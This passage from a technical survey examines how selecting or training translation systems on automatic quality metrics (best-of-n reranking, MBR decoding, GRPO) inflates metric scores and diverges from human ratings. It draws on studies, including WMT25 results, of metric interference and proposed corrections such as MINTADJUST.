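| 3B, one sample | 30.4 | 3.50 | 70.9 |
| 3B, GRPO with COMETKiwi | 22.9 | 3.97 | 69.8 |
| 3B, GRPO with COMETKiwi and BLEU | 34.3 | 3.50 | 72.0 |
| 3B, best of 8 | 31.7 | 2.84 | 74.7 |
| 7B, one sample | 35.2 | 3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7B, GRPO with COMETKiwi | 27.8 | 2.43 | 78.0 |
| 7B, best of 8 | 35.8 | 2.52 | 77.0 |
| 7B, best of 1,024 | 35.4 | 2.31 | 79.1 |

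At 3B, best-of-8 clearly beat both GRPO models on the neural metrics, though the GRPO model with BLEU in its reward had the highest BLEU score. At 7B, GRPO did slightly better than best-of-8 on the neural metrics but lost 7 BLEU points, while best-of-8 lost none. Best-of-8 therefore looks safer, but no one rated the GRPO translations.

### Signs of overoptimisation in translation

For English to Icelandic, the one low-resource pair in the study, larger pools made the translations worse. BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose. The smaller models wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes switched into Chinese. For one source sentence, the candidate selected from a pool of 256 scored 0.41 on COMETKiwi. The one selected from 1,024 scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese. A small pool would probably not have contained this candidate,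 and a language check like the one in RAFT+ would have rejected it.

A milder version of the problem appears with strong models. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, built a system called QUIT that generates candidates in batches of 8 and stops when the best score levels off. After a set number of batches, it checks whether the best COMETKiwi score has risen by more than 0.001 over those batches. If not, it returns the current best candidate. These are the WMT24 results for Hy-MT2, a translation model with 30 billion parameters:

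| Earliest stopping point | COMETKiwi | chrF++ | xCOMET | GEMBA error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 candidates | 82.90 | 48.77 | 88.14 | 2.03 |
| 64 candidates | 83.17 | 48.54 | 88.21 | 2.06 |
| 128 candidates | 83.42 | 48.19 | 88.16 | 2.16 |
| Always 512 candidates | 83.66 | 47.67 | 88.01 | 2.37 |

Selecting from the full pool gives a better score on COMETKiwi, the selector, but worse scores on the other three metrics than the earliest stopping does. The GEMBA penalty comes from Gemma 4, a language model prompted to mark errors, so it is less closely related to COMETKiwi than xCOMET is. TranslateGemma also did worse with the full pool on chrF++ and GEMBA. Qwen3 did worse only on chrF++, and its GEMBA result was slightly better with all 512 candidates. These results suggest that quality declines, but they are not conclusive.

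MBR decoding showed no such reversal on the same data. For Hy-MT2 and TranslateGemma, its chrF++ and GEMBA results were nearly the same with early stopping as with all 512 candidates, and Qwen3 did slightly better with all 512. This fits the earlier observation that MBR decoding tends not to select odd candidates with inflated scores.

### Diminishing gains on whole documents

Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, reranked translations of whole documents and paragraphs between English and Japanese, in pools of 2 to 32. They used three translation models: ALMA-7B, NLLB-200-3.3B and a commercial model from their company, Yaraku. The table gives the improvement in BLEURT with COMETKiwi as the selector, averaged over the three models:

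| Pool size | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per added candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The gains shrink faster than they would if quality and metric errors were both normally distributed and independent. In that case, the fifth doubling of n would add about 54% as much as the first, but here it added 19%. Either good translations are close to a ceiling, or COMETKiwi is less accurate at ranking the best candidates.

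A weaker selector could lower scores even in these small pools. When Mrozinski and colleagues had the language model Gemma 3 list each translation's errors and picked the translation with the lowest penalty, ALMA's COMET-22 score rose from 72.6 to 72.9 with 2 candidates, then fell to 71.3 with 32. They point out that an incomprehensible translation may be marked as one major error, while an understandable but flawed one gets several. BLEURT and a GPT-based judge still showed small gains over no reranking, so whether this selector did harm depends on the metric.

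Reranking also helped less on long documents. With 32 candidates and a selector that scores overlapping sections, BLEURT rose by 5.1 points overall but by only 2.3 for documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens. This may be partly because BLEURT processes at most 512 tokens.

Averaging offers another explanation. Suppose the quality of each sentence varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. A perfect selector choosing among 32 candidates would gain about 21 points on a single sentence. The average over a ten-sentence document has a standard deviation of only 3.2, so choosing among 32 complete documents would gain about 6.5 points. Most candidates contain both good and bad sentences, and the selector can't combine the good ones from different candidates. The study had no human evaluation, so the size of these gains for readers is uncertain.

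### Cost per output

A language model reads the prompt once but has to write every candidate separately. Tan and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

$$2W\,(L_{\text{in}}+nL_{\text{out}})+2W_{\text{QE}}\,nL_{\text{QE}}$$

where $W$ and $W_{\text{QE}}$ are the numbers of weights in the translation model and the metric, and each $L$ is a length in tokens. Generation usually dominates because the metric is much smaller.

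Suppose the prompt and the translation are equally long. Best-of-8 with the 14B model then takes slightly less computation than a single translation from the 72B model, and Tan and colleagues found that the two scored similarly on several neural metrics. At two bytes per weight, the 14B model also needs about 28 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. But the 7B model with 1,024 candidates takes more than 100 times as much computation as the 32B model that it matched in the human evaluation, so large pools make sense mainly when there isn't enough memory for a larger model.

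A graphics card can generate several candidates in parallel, so the wait doesn't always grow in proportion to the computation. Mrozinski and colleagues found that reranking can add little delay if the whole pool fits into one batch and the hardware would otherwise be idle. However, a batch isn't finished until its slowest candidate is. NLLB sometimes failed to stop generating text, which made it slower than the larger ALMA model.

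A system can also save computation by varying the number of candidates per sentence. QUIT, checking for convergence every 64 candidates, made COMETKiwi reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster than always generating 512. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and found that, with TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest continued to improve.

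### What candidate diversity contributes

Selection can only help if the candidates differ in quality. Suppose a model's translations average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and a higher temperature changes these figures to 67 and 8. With 2 candidates, a perfect selector would do better at the lower temperature (72.8 compared with 71.5), but with 32 it would do better at the higher one (83.6 compared with 80.3). A larger pool therefore justifies more varied sampling, provided the selector can recognise the additional bad candidates.

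Mrozinski and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.6, Tan and colleagues at 1.0, and Chen and colleagues at 1.2. None of these experiments varied the temperature alone, so they don't show which temperature is best for a given n.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues provide indirect evidence that more varied samples lead to larger gains. They measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token during greedy decoding, which indicates how varied its samples are likely to be. For TowerPlus-2B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.43 with a sentence's total gain from COMETKiwi reranking and 0.69 with its gain from MBR decoding. The 0.69 may be inflated because COMET-22 both guided MBR decoding and measured the gain. The same measure did not correlate with how many candidates a sentence needed for reranking, so a system can use it to predict which sentences will benefit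 but has to generate some candidates before deciding when to stop.

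## When the metric that built the system also judges it

Most of the gains reported so far were measured with metrics similar to the one used as the reward. Ramos and colleagues, for example, trained with COMET-QE and evaluated with COMET. Most neural translation metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, often starting from similar encoders, so a flawed translation that scores well on one can easily score well on another.

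Suppose a metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with a related metric, and an error of its own. These three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If selecting outputs by this metric raises its score by 2 points, true quality rises by only 1 point on average, while the related metric rises by 1.5. Evaluating the system with the related metric would therefore overstate the improvement by half, even though that metric played no part in the selection.

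*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference. It distinguishes direct interference, where a metric chooses among finished outputs, from indirect interference, where the metric influences the model's weights. Best-of-n selection and MBR decoding cause direct interference, while data filtering, PPO and RAFT cause indirect interference.

### Filtering: a small bias and a real gain

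To measure indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small language model Gemma-2B on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They selected the pairs either at random or by taking those that scored highest on COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. The selections differed greatly between metrics. COMETKiwi's selection shared about 6% of its pairs with each of the others, while xCOMET's and MetricX's shared only about 30 pairs, compared with the roughly 640 that two random selections would share.

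These are the results for English to Chinese, using the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX:

| Data chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 24.4 | 76.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.6 | 79.3 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 77.5 | 59.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

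Each of the three metrics used to filter the training data gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Using only one of them for the comparison would therefore have made that metric look like the best filter. But nearly all the metrics, including those not used for filtering, scored the filtered models above the random baseline.

The results are clearer in the other three directions, where COMETKiwi filtering beat the random sample on every metric. For German to English and Chinese to English, it also beat the other two filters on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX, the metrics those filters used. Interference can't easily explain that result. The other filters were less reliable. From English to German, xCOMET filtering lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6.

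### MBR decoding: a larger distortion

For direct interference, the team used Tower-v2-7B, a strong translation model, and chose among 20 candidates per sentence by MBR decoding. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
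| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |

Using COMET as the selector raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF and BLEU by more than 3. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* estimates that people would agree with a COMET difference of that size more than 90% of the time, but the estimate assumes that nobody used COMET to build the system.

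The fall in BLEURT is weaker evidence of harm than the fall in chrF. It was only 0.34 points and disappeared with 50 candidates or with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower. In the other three directions, MBR decoding with COMET raised BLEURT but still lowered chrF.

Language models used as judges cause interference too. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

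### The same distortion in single sentences and human scores

Average scores can't show whether a few sentences or all of them cause the disagreement, so Pombal and colleagues also compared individual sentences. They first switched from the 7B Tower model to the 70B one, an improvement that didn't involve a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences.

They then compared the 7B model's MBR translations with its greedy ones. COMET and chrF still changed in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, but for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on the relationship between COMET and chrF. COMET scores can therefore be inflated even when COMET was not used for selection.

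This analysis alone can't show whether the COMET scores were inflated or the chrF scores were unfairly low, so the team repeated it with human scores from WMT24. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which used MBR decoding with COMET, and GPT-4, which did not, against four other systems. They found a similar distortion, with COMET giving Tower a larger lead than its human scores justified. Automatic metrics had also ranked this version of Tower first on all 11 language pairs at WMT24, but human raters did not rank it first on all of them.

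Direct selection probably distorts the evaluation more than filtering does, because errors in individual scores carry over into it. If COMET overrates one of the 20 candidates by 5 points, MBR decoding is more likely to return it, and COMET then scores the same text again. With filtering, the metric scores the training pairs, not the new translations it later judges. Random errors on 80,000 pairs largely average out, and the model learns only the metric preferences that recur across many pairs. This may also be why professional translators confirmed a gain from QE fine-tuning.

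But indirect interference isn't always mild. Pombal and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or RAFT, which can strengthen a systematic error in every round. In He and colleagues' worst run with COMET-QE, COMET scores rose while BLEURT scores collapsed.

### Judging with a different metric

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a metric that the system didn't use. This assumes that the two metrics make independent errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag tested that assumption with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with many metrics.

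Selecting translations with the reference-free MetricX raised scores on two metrics not used in the selection. Averaged over 14 language pairs, xCOMET-XXL rose from 82.3 to 84.4 and KIWI-XXL from 76.8 to 78.3. Yet human raters, who marked errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs, judged the selected translations worse overall than greedy ones.

Other single metrics gave similar results. Raters evaluated translations selected with eight of them. None generally improved on greedy decoding, and in four cases the selected translations were significantly worse. Kovacs and colleagues think that selecting with a single metric mainly improves fluency, which modern language models have already mastered, at the expense of accuracy. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, MBR decoding with MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but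 raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

These findings conflict with earlier studies in which raters preferred MBR decoding. The most likely reason is that the underlying systems have improved, so there is less for selection to fix. Gains measured on an older model may not carry over to a current one.

Word-overlap metrics such as chrF assume that the human reference is a good translation, which limits their value as independent judges even though they are not trained on human ratings. In this study, raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the references in all six language pairs, so a lower chrF may mean only that a system has moved away from a mediocre reference. In the WMT24 data, chrF was by far the worst of the tested metrics at ranking Tower against other systems.

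### Selecting with several metrics

Another approach is to make the selection harder to exploit. In the simplest method that Kovacs and colleagues tested, each metric ranks the 128 candidates and the system returns the one with the best average rank. Using ranks avoids converting the metrics to a common scale.

One Chinese sentence shows how this helps. A customer asks whether an item has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose an English translation in which the item is out of stock. xCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score, while a human rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. Both KIWI-XXL (0.70 against 0.83) and COMET-22 (0.68 against 0.74) scored it well below the greedy translation. Averaging all the metrics led to a clumsy but accurate translation.

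The best group of metrics in the human evaluation contained only those whose licences allow commercial use. It included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF and BLEU, but nothing from the xCOMET or COMETKiwi families. Raters scored its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it was the best system on five of the six language pairs. In the German and English results, it beat greedy decoding on five of seven types of text but did slightly worse on news in both languages.

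Averaging metrics reduces only the errors they don't share. In the model at the start of this section, half of any gain in a single metric's score is real. Selecting by the average of four such metrics raises the real share to 62%. Adding more metrics can't raise it above 67%, because the shared error remains.

Ensembles also make evaluation harder. If a developer uses every good metric to select outputs, none is left to evaluate the system, so the developer has to set some aside or pay for human ratings. Even a held-out metric may share some of the ensemble's errors.

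### Correcting the scores with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a method, MINTADJUST, for correcting the inflated scores. It trains a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using only translations that no metric helped to select. The evaluator then replaces the COMET score of every translation with this prediction. For example, if COMET gives a selected translation 90, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics normally get a COMET score of 87, the adjusted score is 87.

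They tested the method on WMT24 comparisons between Tower with MBR decoding and other systems. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, first for all opponents and then for only the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro):

| Judge | All opponents | Strongest opponents |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, the metric used for selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
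| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

COMET ranked the systems at least as accurately as the supposedly safer alternatives, so switching to one of them would not have helped here. MINTADJUST was the most accurate, but its lead over COMET was negligible against all opponents and small against the strongest. For English to Ukrainian, MINTADJUST lowered accuracy against all opponents from 0.814 to 0.715.

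A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866. But a plain average of the same metrics, scaled sentence by sentence, reached 0.846, so most of the improvement came from choosing better metrics. The team also compared these versions on the test data, which favours whichever version happened to fit that data best.

MINTADJUST needs no human ratings, but the evaluator must know which metric interfered and must have translations from systems that didn't use it. The method also assumes that the other metrics are less distorted. If they all overrate the same fluent mistranslation, the regression will predict a high COMET score for it too.

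### Automatic and human ranks at WMT

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that their automatic scores might favour systems that rerank with QE metrics or use MBR decoding. The ranking, called AutoRank, combined scores from MetricX, xCOMET, COMETKiwi and GEMBA, which was run with two language models. It gives the best system a score of 1 and the worst a score equal to the number of systems.

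The human results followed in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The clearest case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers had trained by GRPO with xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA as rewards. It came first in AutoRank on 15 of 16 language pairs, but human raters gave it a share of first place on only two. The table compares it with the machine system that raters scored highest. Human ranks are ranges because some differences are not statistically significant, and they include the human translations:

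| Language pair | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Top machine system | Its human score | Its AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 6.7 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 4.4 |
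| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 4.4 |

The organisers suggest that Shy's training on similar metrics may explain the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that most QE metrics can't detect. For Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++ and still ranked Shy first, while human raters ranked it sixth. Shy still did well in the human evaluation, where it was the best constrained entry (an open model with at most 20 billion parameters) on ten language pairs.

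A more direct comparison is between the open model EuroLLM-9B and Laniqo, an entry whose developers fine-tuned that model and selected translations with QE metrics and MBR decoding. For English to Italian, Laniqo had an AutoRank of 7.6, far better than EuroLLM-9B's 15.2. Human raters scored Laniqo significantly lower, at 53.4 points against 56.6 for EuroLLM-9B, even though the organisers' generic prompts may have put EuroLLM-9B at a disadvantage. Laniqo's developers also changed the weights, so the selection step may not be the only cause of the reversal.

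Building a system with metrics doesn't necessarily lower its rank in human evaluation. Wenyiil, which combined MBR decoding, QE selection and automatic post-editing, tied for first place with two other systems in English-to-Ukrainian translation. Metric interference makes a system's automatic scores unreliable, but its translations may still be excellent.

### What human evaluation assumes

Human evaluation avoids the errors that metrics share, but it depends on careful, consistent raters. Kocmi and colleagues measured how well different WMT25 annotators' scores correlated on the same texts. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. In those two languages, a difference of a few points is convincing only if it is measured over many segments.

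A second evaluation of English-to-Serbian translations shows how much scores can depend on the rater. A translation researcher rescored 40 documents and gave Claude 4 an average of 63.2, compared with 85.9 in the official evaluation. Shy's average hardly changed, from 86.4 to 85.8. Official raters had also marked every word as an error in some translations that used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, which made the quality of those translations hard to judge.

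Automatic metrics can also affect which systems people evaluate. WMT25 could collect human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair and used AutoRank to choose them, after reserving eight places for the best constrained entries. A good system that the metrics underrated might not have received human ratings.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranks this year's systems with a metric based on a language model. Qwen-MT-Lumen, which Wang and colleagues trained on scores from another language model, consistently ranks near the top. Its high ranking is weak evidence of quality because the two language models may give high scores to similar translations.

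The FACET metric also ranks human translators who edited machine output 1.3 on average, and those who translated from scratch 13.3. Edited translations may be better because the translator starts from a good draft. But the metric may also give higher scores to wording that resembles machine translation, and only human ratings can distinguish between the two explanations.
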